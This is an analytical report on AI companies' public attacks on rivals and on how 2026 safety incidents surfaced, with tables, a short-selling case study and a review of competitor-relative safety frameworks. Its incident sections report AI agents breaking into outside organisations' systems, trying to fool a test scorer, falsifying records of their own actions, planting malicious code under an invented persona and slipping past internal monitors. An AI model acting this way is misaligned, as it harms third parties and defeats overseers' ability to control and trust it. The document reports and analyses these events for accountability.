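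On 29 September Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic concluded that Z.ai had released a dangerous model without meaningful protection, though it acknowledged that defenders could use the model too.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it sells a closed model that competes with GLM-5.3. It also chose the attacks. The comparison partly reflects the difference between open and closed models, since anyone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own computers can leave out Z.ai's screening systems. However, the ability to run the model without that screening is also the danger Anthropic was describing.

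Other testers can try similar attacks on GLM-5.3, but OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot a day later was based on activity that only OpenAI had seen.

Z.ai can't recall downloaded copies of its model, so Anthropic's warning was more useful to companies that needed to strengthen their defences and to anyone deciding how to release the next model like it.

### Which kinds of claim held up?

Claims about published documents or product behavior held up best. For example, Grok 4 did lack a system card, and it did look up Musk's opinions. Claims about motives held up worst. No later evidence confirmed that Altman wanted the government to punish Anthropic, or that Anthropic had warned about Mythos to sell it.

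Technical staff made several of the stronger claims, but the subject of a claim may matter more than the speaker's job. Marks went beyond his evidence when he used xAI's missing documents to make claims about what the company had done internally. Amodei, a chief executive, made accusations about Altman in a memo that also included a sound argument about what information is unavailable to a model.

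The claims that were easiest to check were seldom new. Willison had noticed the missing card before Barak and Marks wrote about it, and Achiam repeated a doubt that others had already explained in more detail. Barak and Marks added attention and perhaps some authority, since they knew what a serious lab would normally publish. When accusers had new information, it usually came from private records that nobody else could examine. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 were the main exception, because they produced new evidence about a model that others could test.

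None of these attacks exposed a hidden safety failure inside another American lab. The worst facts about Grok 4 came from xAI's own model card and from people who tried it. Even where a company changed its behaviour, the attack was at most one cause among several.

Some attacks are almost impossible to disprove. For example, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, Altman said he didn't know whether the company's AI development was safe. Anthropic could hardly refute a statement about what Altman didn't know, and investors learned nothing from it about Anthropic's safeguards.

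The table can't show how often competitors' attacks turn out to be right, because its cases were chosen rather than randomly sampled. Most of them attracted press coverage, which favours famous companies and quotable insults. A private warning that led to a quiet fix would probably be missing.

| Attack | Could outsiders check it? | Was it new? | What held up | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
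| OpenAI and Anthropic researchers on Grok 4, July 2025 | Yes for the missing card; no for internal testing | No | The card was missing; the claim that xAI did no testing remains unproven | xAI published a card after six weeks |
| Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, February 2026 | Partly | No | Advertising was coming to ChatGPT; OpenAI rejected the kind shown | Both companies made public promises about advertising |
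| US companies on Chinese distillation, 2025–2026 | Mostly not | Yes | US agencies backed the main charge; the effect on safety remains uncertain | A government advisory and tighter access controls |
| Amodei's memo on OpenAI's contract, March 2026 | Yes for the technical argument; no for motives | Partly | The worry about bulk data had some basis | Amodei apologised; OpenAI had already changed the contract |
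| Altman on the marketing of Mythos, April 2026 | Yes for the danger; no for the motive | No | Later evidence suggests the danger was real; the motive remains unknown | No clear change |
| Achiam on Anthropic's governance, June 2026 | Partly | No | The Trust had not faced a public test | No clear change |
| Anthropic on GLM-5.3's safeguards, September 2026 | Yes | Partly | CAISI and Irregular also found strong cyber abilities; the bypass rates are Anthropic's own | A warning to defenders; Z.ai can't recall downloaded copies |

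## Who brought the AI safety failures of 2026 to light?

The AI companies' public attacks exposed no hidden safety failure at an American competitor, but several such failures became public in 2026 in other ways. In most cases, a lab was training or testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) when the agents got into other people's computer systems. The delay in the table is the time from the earliest event to the first public account that named the developer. For the Medicare breach, it is the time from the earliest event to the month the Australian government found out.

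| Failure | When | Who found it | How it came out | Delay | Known role of a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | About 10 days | None |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | Anthropic | Anthropic, 30 July | At least three months | OpenAI's admission prompted the search |
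| A fourth Claude intrusion | January | Anthropic | Anthropic, September | About eight months | The same, less directly |
| Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people in a UK government test | Late July | UK AI Security Institute | The institute, 4 August | About 10 days | None |
| A Meta model broke into another company | Apparently May | Irregular, a testing company | The Information, then Meta, 5 August | About three months | Possibly Anthropic's search |
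| Google's Gemini broke into three companies | May | Irregular | Google, 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked | Four months | Possibly Anthropic's search |
| OpenAI agents exchanged messages on public wikis | From May | Outside researchers | The researchers, September | Four months | None |
| OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, which distributes software | May | Outside researchers | The researchers, September | Four months | None |
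| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal | June | Unclear | The government learned of it in September | About three months | None |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents had gaps | As of July | METR | METR, October | Three months | None |

The last column can't show whether a competitor privately alerted a reporter or a regulator, which may have happened. The table also leaves out failures that nobody found, so companies that search hard look worse than companies that never looked and have nothing to report. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to find the six behind its first three incidents, or about one in 23,500.

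### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose model was responsible, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

OpenAI's security alert came three days later. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company admitted its part the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The admission was quick, but OpenAI had little to gain by waiting, because Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI.

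OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or realise what it meant.

In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives pressed the company to publish more. OpenAI then invited in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents instead seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked,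 so that they could fool it.

About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications were small, but they suggest that reading the logs may not be enough to settle a dispute between AI companies.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them question its staff, access it would have been unlikely to give a competitor. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They spent six days on site and focused on the week of the attack, so they didn't examine the earlier warnings or judge OpenAI's response. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish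 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

METR wants independent investigators to look into such incidents more thoroughly, for example to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, covered some of what the August report had left out. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI had used in July to watch its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as its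 GPT-6 Astra. The researchers could find this weakness in OpenAI's internal practices only because OpenAI gave them access, but OpenAI fixed at least part of it, and none of the rival attacks on American labs clearly achieved as much.

### One admission led to others

Anthropic says OpenAI's admission prompted it to search its own records. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, Claude was trying to break into a fictional company as an exercise. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left a connection open.

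Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July and tried to reach the three organisations Claude had broken into. The two it reached hadn't noticed the break-ins, and might never have known about them without the search. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July and urged other labs to check their own records.

Irregular also ran tests for OpenAI, Meta and Google. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected labs about the problem in late July. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection before Anthropic's search. OpenAI's admission therefore probably helped uncover the incidents at Meta and Google, through Anthropic and Irregular.

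Accounts differ on when Irregular told Google. 凤凰网科技's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, gives the date as May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) gives it as July, which fits Anthropic's account better.

A competitor's attack could hardly have had this effect. A competitor that accused Anthropic of careless testing in mid-July would have had no evidence, because it couldn't see the relevant records, and Anthropic could have dismissed the charge as self-serving. OpenAI accused nobody else, but its admission showed every lab what to look for and gave reporters and politicians a reason to ask each of the others whether the same thing had happened there.

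That made silence riskier. A company that knows about an incident does better to admit it if

qL > D,

where q is the chance that somebody else will expose it, L is the damage if they do, and D is the damage from admitting it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that exposure would cost a company $50 million and an admission would cost $20 million. If the chance of exposure is 0.2, silence costs $10 million on average, so the company keeps quiet. After another lab's admission, the chance of exposure might rise to 0.5. Admitting the incident might also cost only $10 million, because it would no longer look like one company's peculiar failing. Silence would then cost $25 million on average, and the company would do better to speak.

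Meta took advantage of not being the first company to have such a failure reported. Its spokesperson said its model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", according to Fortune (2026).

When Anthropic commented on OpenAI's incident, it praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed ways its own case differed. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, while Claude had used a connection that was already open. Anthropic had also found its incidents itself, and it thought they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The comparison was flattering to Anthropic but added no facts about OpenAI that OpenAI hadn't already published.

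The comparison also looked less flattering by September, when a fuller assessment led Anthropic to call its models' behaviour misaligned. The assessment included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's first scan had missed the transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Even a lab that searches its own records in good faith can miss an incident, and in this case preparing for an outside review helped uncover one.

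### What came out through the press

Mann broke the news of Meta's incident in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, an exclusive in The Information. Meta confirmed the incident on 5 August and promised a full account later, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". In a letter about the incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) soon called for federal testing standards and a duty to disclose such failures.

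Google kept quiet for about seven weeks after Irregular's notice. On 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal contacted it, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies during tests in May. Google said it hadn't thought public disclosure necessary because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. That is a reasonable argument for treating the incidents as minor but a less convincing reason for silence, because other labs could have learned from them and Google had an obvious interest in deciding that they didn't matter.

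Kai Chen, who leads alignment at OpenAI, told the Journal that a finding could be worth sharing even if it had caused no harm. Chen was explaining OpenAI's own reporting policy. Readers could easily take the remark as a criticism of Google, but it gave them no new information about Gemini.

In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that the public had heard about separate breakouts at four companies, when much of the trouble came from one fault at one supplier, Irregular. Irregular was better placed than any competitor to see the common cause, but the four labs were its customers, which gave it a reason to let them decide when to go public.

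Willison suspects that a tip led the Journal to ask Google about the incidents. If so, the tip could have come from almost anyone who knew about them, including someone at a competing lab.

Reporters also added to what companies had disclosed. In October, Anthropic described some unwanted activity by its agents without naming the websites involved. The New York Times then reported that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

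### Government testers and outside researchers

The UK's AI Security Institute published much faster than the labs' testing partner or its customers. It ran its tests from 25 to 28 July and reported the problem on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Across 122 attempts at two exercises, the institute found 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions on the live internet.

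In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and invented a second person to vouch for it. Another user spotted the code and warned people publicly. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so its report embarrassed the institute as well as Anthropic. A few of the 19 cases involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI had little reason to draw attention to Claude's behaviour.

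In September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. About a week later, three of the four reported that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems in May, an attack OpenAI hadn't disclosed. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries.

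Some of this evidence was on public websites, where a competitor could have found it without access to OpenAI's records. In these cases, the fact that competitors had no right to inspect OpenAI doesn't fully explain why none of them published the story first. Perhaps none was looking, or perhaps one found the messages and kept quiet because its own agents might have left similar traces elsewhere.

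OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, soon after the wiki report, along with six accounts of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. It also introduced a process for staff to report problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. The researchers' discovery may have hastened the announcement, but OpenAI had probably started work on the framework before the wiki report came out.

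The victim of a failure could also be among the last to hear of it. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets its staff stop training if a model goes online without permission.

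### What employees revealed

Employees can describe plans, doubts and unreleased models that product tests and public websites would not reveal. They also exposed about 17% of the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues traced.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years as a researcher, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no one else to do it safely (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

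Coxon could compare the two companies from the inside, and he criticised both, so he wasn't obviously favouring one. Outsiders still couldn't easily check his claims about their cultures, but two current Anthropic employees supported parts of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10% and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who had called the release of Grok 4 "reckless" the year before, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior staff were the most worried.

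Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, a charge like the one Altman had made about Mythos. Hubinger's admission is hard to explain as marketing, because a company that sells itself on safety gains little when its own head of alignment science says it has no plan for its most important safety problem. Readers would have had more reason to doubt Hubinger if he had said this about OpenAI.

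In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI development.

On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal didn't make it safe.

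## Does the prospect of attack make companies disclose more or less?

AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own safety, so competitors' attacks may matter more for their effect on what a company publishes than for what they reveal directly. A lab that expects a competitor to find a problem has a reason to fix it, or to announce it first and on its own terms. But the lab may also publish less, for fear that a competitor will use whatever it discloses in an advertisement.

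Suppose two models each have a serious weakness in two of ten dangerous areas. One developer tests all ten areas and reports two problems. The other tests only three and finds, on average, 0.6 problems. The second developer can truthfully say that its tests found fewer problems, and a customer who compares only the counts will choose the model that was tested less thoroughly.

Finance offers some evidence on which effect is stronger, because a US regulator once made it easier to short the shares of some companies but not others.

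### An experiment with short selling

Until 2007, US rules made it harder to sell shares short while their price was falling. If the last sale was at $28.05 and the best offer from a buyer was $28.00, an ordinary shareholder could sell at once for $28.00, but a short seller had to wait for a buyer at $28.05. To find out whether the restriction did any good, in 2004 the SEC ranked the shares in the Russell 3000, an index of large US companies, by trading volume and picked every third one. From May 2005 to July 2007, it suspended the rule for these 986 pilot companies and kept it for the others. Because the choice was close to random, later differences between the two groups could be attributed to the rule.

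*Short Selling and Earnings Management* (Fang, Huang and Karpoff, 2016) found that the pilot companies manipulated their profits less. Their accounts showed fewer signs that they had shifted profit from one year to another through accounting judgements, such as when to count a sale. They also became less likely to beat a profit target by a tiny margin, which is often a sign of manipulation. Both measures returned to their earlier levels when the experiment ended. Frauds that pilot companies had begun before the experiment were also more likely to come to light.

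Disclosure seemed to improve too. Clinch, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Short Selling and Firms' Disclosure of Bad News*, found that pilot companies became about 5% more likely to warn investors voluntarily of bad results, and gave these warnings about two days earlier. They released bad quarterly results only about a fifth of a day earlier. The effects were stronger for moderately bad news and appeared only among companies that had already been issuing forecasts regularly. The threat of attack seems to have made fairly open companies a little more open, with little effect on the others.

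But a company can publish sooner and still say less. *Short Selling Pressure, Stock Price Behavior, and Management Forecast Precision* (Li and Zhang, 2014) found that pilot companies in the same experiment made their bad-news forecasts about 17% less precise, and that those with bad results wrote annual reports that were harder to read. *Short Sellers and Long-Run Management Forecasts* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) found that pilot companies issued more good news about the distant future but no more bad news. All three studies could be right, since a manager who fears short sellers might warn investors two days early, give a wide range instead of a single figure, and add good news about the next five years.

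### Why the experiment proves less than it seems to

Later work casts doubt on these results. *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (Black, Desai and colleagues, 2024) argues that by 2005 the rule hardly hindered anyone. It delayed a short sale by minutes, which matters little to someone who expects a company to decline over several months. The paper compared 985 pilot companies with 1,969 others and found no sign that short sellers built up larger positions in the pilot companies, or that those companies' shares did worse.

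Managers might still have feared attacks that never came. Black and colleagues couldn't test this directly, but they searched the business press and read every comment letter the SEC received about the experiment, and found no objections from managers. By contrast, when US accounting rule-makers proposed in 1993 that companies count employees' stock options as an expense, managers took their complaints to Congress. Clinch and colleagues cite a survey in which 85% of executives wanted the short-selling rule back, but the New York Stock Exchange conducted it in 2008, during a financial crisis, so it is weak evidence of what managers feared in 2005.

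Black and colleagues reproduced the finding on manipulated profits from the original data and code, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when they made a small change to the method. Fang and colleagues had compared each company's accounts with those of a company that was similarly profitable the year before. Black and colleagues matched companies on the current year's profits instead.

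Researchers have also reused the experiment to test 434 different outcomes, from workplace safety to how analysts round their forecasts, according to *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2022). The original papers reported 219 of them as statistically significant, but only about ten percent of those remained so when Heath and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

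At the usual standard of significance, one test in 20 finds an effect where none exists, so 434 tests of a rule that did nothing would produce about 22 apparent discoveries. Researchers reported ten times as many, so bad luck in independent tests can't be the whole explanation. Some effects were real, since short sellers did trade more often in the pilot shares. Researchers may also have chosen the samples and methods that gave a clear result, without meaning to mislead anyone.

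The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the threat of attack improves disclosure, and also weak evidence that it doesn't, because the change it studied barely raised the threat. *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?* (2019) used the amount of short selling to estimate which companies had bad news to hide. It concluded that managers generally withhold bad news, but do so less when they face a high risk of being sued. Critics may therefore do the most good where companies already risk being sued for withholding bad news.

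### What openness has cost AI companies

AI companies' system cards contain plenty of material for an attack, such as o3's many wrong answers to factual questions. Yet clear cases of a company quoting a competitor's card against it are hard to find. The attacking company's card usually contains something just as embarrassing, so it can expect the competitor to respond by quoting that.

Competitors have used other disclosures against the companies that made them. When Anthropic warned about Mythos, Altman accused it of marketing through fear. Anthropic used OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in to explain why its own incidents were less serious. Z.ai let anyone download GLM-5.3, which made it easier for Anthropic to test the model's safeguards and publicise their failure.

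Companies have also come under pressure for saying nothing. Researchers at two competitors criticized xAI for failing to publish a system card for Grok 4, and Google had to explain its seven weeks of silence about Gemini's break-ins after a newspaper asked. But neither case shows that silence harms a company more than openness does. We learn of silence only when somebody notices that something is missing, and a missing test result is much harder to notice than a missing system card.

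Even a neutral judge can make a company that discloses a practice look worse than companies that stay silent. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies in July for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing fitted in with its internal use of a model, saying that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The index then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand. It gave no other company this advice, although the others may have been doing the same or worse. OpenAI still received the joint highest grade for risk assessment, so the reviewers did not obviously mark it down for the admission.

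### Who discloses what

One of the index's six categories covers information sharing. The table compares the July grades with the previous December's grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The last column shows which companies answered the July edition's questionnaire about their safety practices.

| Company | Information sharing, December 2025 | Information sharing, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 questionnaire |
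|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A− | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | B | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D− | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | C− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D | No |
| xAI | C | D | No |
| DeepSeek | C− | D− | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | D− | No |

Six of the eight companies that appear in both editions got a lower grade in July, while Google DeepMind and Meta improved. Only Anthropic published both its model's system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model) and a full description of how the model should behave. OpenAI published only the description, xAI published some of its system prompts, and the other six published neither.

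The grades are a rough measure of disclosure. The category also covers voluntary commitments and lobbying, so OpenAI's opposition to SB 53, a California AI safety bill, counted against it. The panel changed slightly between editions, and the evidence it reviewed ended on 3 June 2026, before that summer's series of admissions. Still, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that the developers of large AI models became less transparent in 2025, after improving the year before.

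xAI's grade is the most relevant to rival attacks, because competitors had attacked it specifically for failing to publish. It went on to publish several system cards, yet its grade for information sharing fell from C to D between December and July. The attack may have won a particular document without making the company more open in general.

The four companies that ignored the questionnaire had the four lowest overall scores. Answering it was only one of the 37 indicators that counted towards the grade. Companies with little to show also had less reason to answer, much as the unravelling argument predicts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports Mistral's objection that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since businesses that use those models can add their own safety controls. That might excuse some missing safeguards,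 but it doesn't explain why a company would not answer the questionnaire.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest in the questionnaire at first but that it was now influencing their internal discussions. He has an obvious reason to say so. Still, a company may find it easier to answer a body that asks every company the same questions than a competitor that asks only the embarrassing ones.

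### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some safety frameworks give companies another reason to care about their competitors' safety practices. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Under such a policy, a company might weaken its safeguards because a competitor had released a similar model with weaker ones.

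If a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, a second company may gain little by refusing, and its safeguards cost money and annoy customers. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions for this kind of reason only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. By October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

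OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 but attached more conditions. Before relaxing its own safeguards, it must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

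Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these judgements reliably. A company would have to establish that a competitor's model is dangerous, that its safeguards are weaker, and that copying it would do little extra harm. Companies find it hard to measure even their own models' abilities. A competitor may also keep some of its safeguards secret for security reasons, so outsiders could mistake good protection for none.

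The last judgement can be wrong even if the first two are right. A terrorist may not know which model is the most helpful, may find it awkward to switch, or may get more from two models than from one. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users. Others add up across models. Suppose one company's model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and a second company's safeguards keep its own risk at 0.1%. The chance that at least one escapes is about 1.1%. If the second company drops to its competitor's standard, that chance rises to nearly 2%, though the company can still say it has done nothing worse than its competitor. Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline has killed more passengers.

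These clauses give a company another reason to accuse a competitor. A company that says "Their model is dangerous and they have done nothing about it" is attacking a competitor, but it is also making most of the argument it needs to relax its own safeguards. An accusation that loses the company some customers could still be worth making if it lets the company skip an expensive precaution. The company also has a reason to believe the accusation too readily, and Williams and colleagues warn that a company may underestimate its competitors' safeguards and overestimate its own.

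OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger. A company that has to confirm its competitor's failings and publish supporting information would give outsiders evidence they can check, which most attacks by rivals don't. A clause that relies on the company's private judgement doesn't require that evidence. Both kinds of clause can still discourage candour, because a lab that admits a gap in its safeguards may give every competitor an excuse to weaken its own in the same way.

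The next table shows what the six policies said in October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, and what reviewers or journalists reported about them in 2026.

| Company | Comparison with competitors, October 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones | February revision made delays depend on Anthropic having a "significant lead" |
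| OpenAI | Could adjust safeguards, under several conditions | Still allowed adjustments that depend on competitors, in July |
| Google DeepMind | Might adjust security if similar public models have weaker security | Had in effect dropped earlier commitments to pause, in July |
| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if the threat would not occur without that particular model | Had weakened its commitments to pause, in July |
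| Microsoft | Compares a model with available tools, including open-weight models | Outside the index |
| Amazon | Compares a model with public research and existing tools | Outside the index |

Google DeepMind had gone further in February 2025, when it said in its framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted them. It removed that line in September but still said that some of its measures would benefit society much less if competitors didn't adopt them.

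Anthropic's revised policy is the most striking change. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes its commitment to delay a potentially catastrophic model only until the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Unlike the older clause, which depended on a competitor's carelessness, this one depends on a competitor's progress, so a competitor could help to release Anthropic from its promise by announcing an impressive model. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

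Anthropic could answer that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. That is a serious argument, but every company that believes it is the careful one could make it equally well.

### Why AI companies hold back

A company that knows something damaging about a competitor may have good commercial reasons not to disclose it. Anthropic buys computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns xAI, so attacking Grok would mean attacking one of its own suppliers. SpaceX has a similar reason not to attack Anthropic, since it earns more as demand for Claude grows. Google invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power while its own Gemini models compete with Claude. Microsoft and Nvidia, which had already invested in OpenAI, agreed in November 2025 to invest in Anthropic too.

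Investors who own stakes in both companies have little to gain from a feud. Suppose an attack lowers the target's market value by $6 billion, of which $5 billion moves to the accuser and $1 billion is lost because some customers give up on AI. An investor who owns 10% of each company gains $500 million on the accuser and loses $600 million on the target, for a net loss of $100 million. That investor would prefer that the companies settle the matter privately or leave it unsettled.

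It is hard to tell whether such ties have silenced anyone. Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticised Grok 4 in July 2025, before SpaceX owned xAI, and Anthropic's most prominent attacks since then have been on OpenAI and Chinese companies. But OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor, so Anthropic had enough reason to focus on it regardless of any ties to its supplier.

Fear of retaliation is easier to see. Altman responded to Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials by attacking the company. A critic can also lose access to the other company's models. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in 2025, though its stated reason was unrelated to criticism.

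Individual researchers can also be reluctant to criticise. Boaz Barak hesitated before criticising Grok 4, and a more cautious person might have stayed quiet. Former employees may have signed agreements not to criticise their old employer, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers marked Meta down for actively enforcing one.

An accusation can also lead to rules that bind the accuser. After Meta's break-in, a US senator's office called for federal rules on testing and disclosure. A company that is lobbying against such rules will be reluctant to supply evidence for them. OpenAI opposed SB 53, while the reviewers found Anthropic's attitude to safety regulation generally positive, so OpenAI has more reason than Anthropic to keep quiet about dangers common to the whole industry.

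Tegmark argues that the companies brought this on themselves and might have avoided the worst of the race by pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law. A law that applied to all of them would at least weaken the excuse in their competitor clauses, because a company could no longer point to a competitor free to operate without the same safeguards.

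## Where can an AI company take a complaint about a rival today?

Besides criticizing a rival publicly, an AI company can take its complaint to several places. Lawmakers designed few of these routes for competitors, so whether a company may complain matters as much as how strong its evidence is.

| Route | Who can start it | What it covers | What the complainant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil lawsuit | Someone the other company has injured | Broken contracts, stolen secrets, false advertising and similar wrongs | Facts that make the claim plausible |
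| Incident report under California's SB 53 | Any member of the public | Critical safety incidents | A date, a short description and the reason it qualifies |
| Lawsuit under SB 53 | California's attorney general only | Broken safety frameworks, false statements about catastrophic risk | Evidence that will stand up in court |
| Complaint under the EU's AI Act | A company that builds products on the model | Breaches of the Act by the model's developer | A reasoned account of the facts and the rules broken |
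| Advertising challenge | Anyone, usually for a fee | National advertising | A good reason to question the claim |
| Lawsuit over a share prospectus | An investor who bought shares sold under it | Important errors and omissions | Proof of where the shares came from |
| Tip to the SEC | Anyone | Breaches of securities law | No fixed standard |

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and started xAI in 2023. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California state court, arguing that they had abandoned the non-profit mission he had funded. He dropped the case that June and filed a new one in federal court in August. In May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The dispute was over OpenAI's move away from its original non-profit form, so the verdict doesn't show how safe its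 models are.

Musk could bring this case because he was a co-founder and donor. Owning a competitor gave him no extra right to sue, and Anthropic or Google would have had no such promise to enforce.

The lawsuit did put evidence on the record that could not have been compelled through a post or interview. The most useful evidence about OpenAI's governance came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, who testified under oath in October 2025. He described a 52-page memo he wrote for OpenAI's independent directors before they removed Altman in November 2023. In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" to colleagues. He also confirmed that in the days after the removal, the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic.

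Journalists had already reported parts of this story, but now a participant had confirmed it under oath, and lawyers could question him about his sources. Sutskever said that much of his material had come from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. That weakens the memo as evidence of what Altman did, but it still shows what information the directors had when they acted. The testimony bears on safety because directors can't supervise a company if they can't trust what its chief executive tells them. It didn't show that any particular model was dangerous, and it came out nearly two years after the events.

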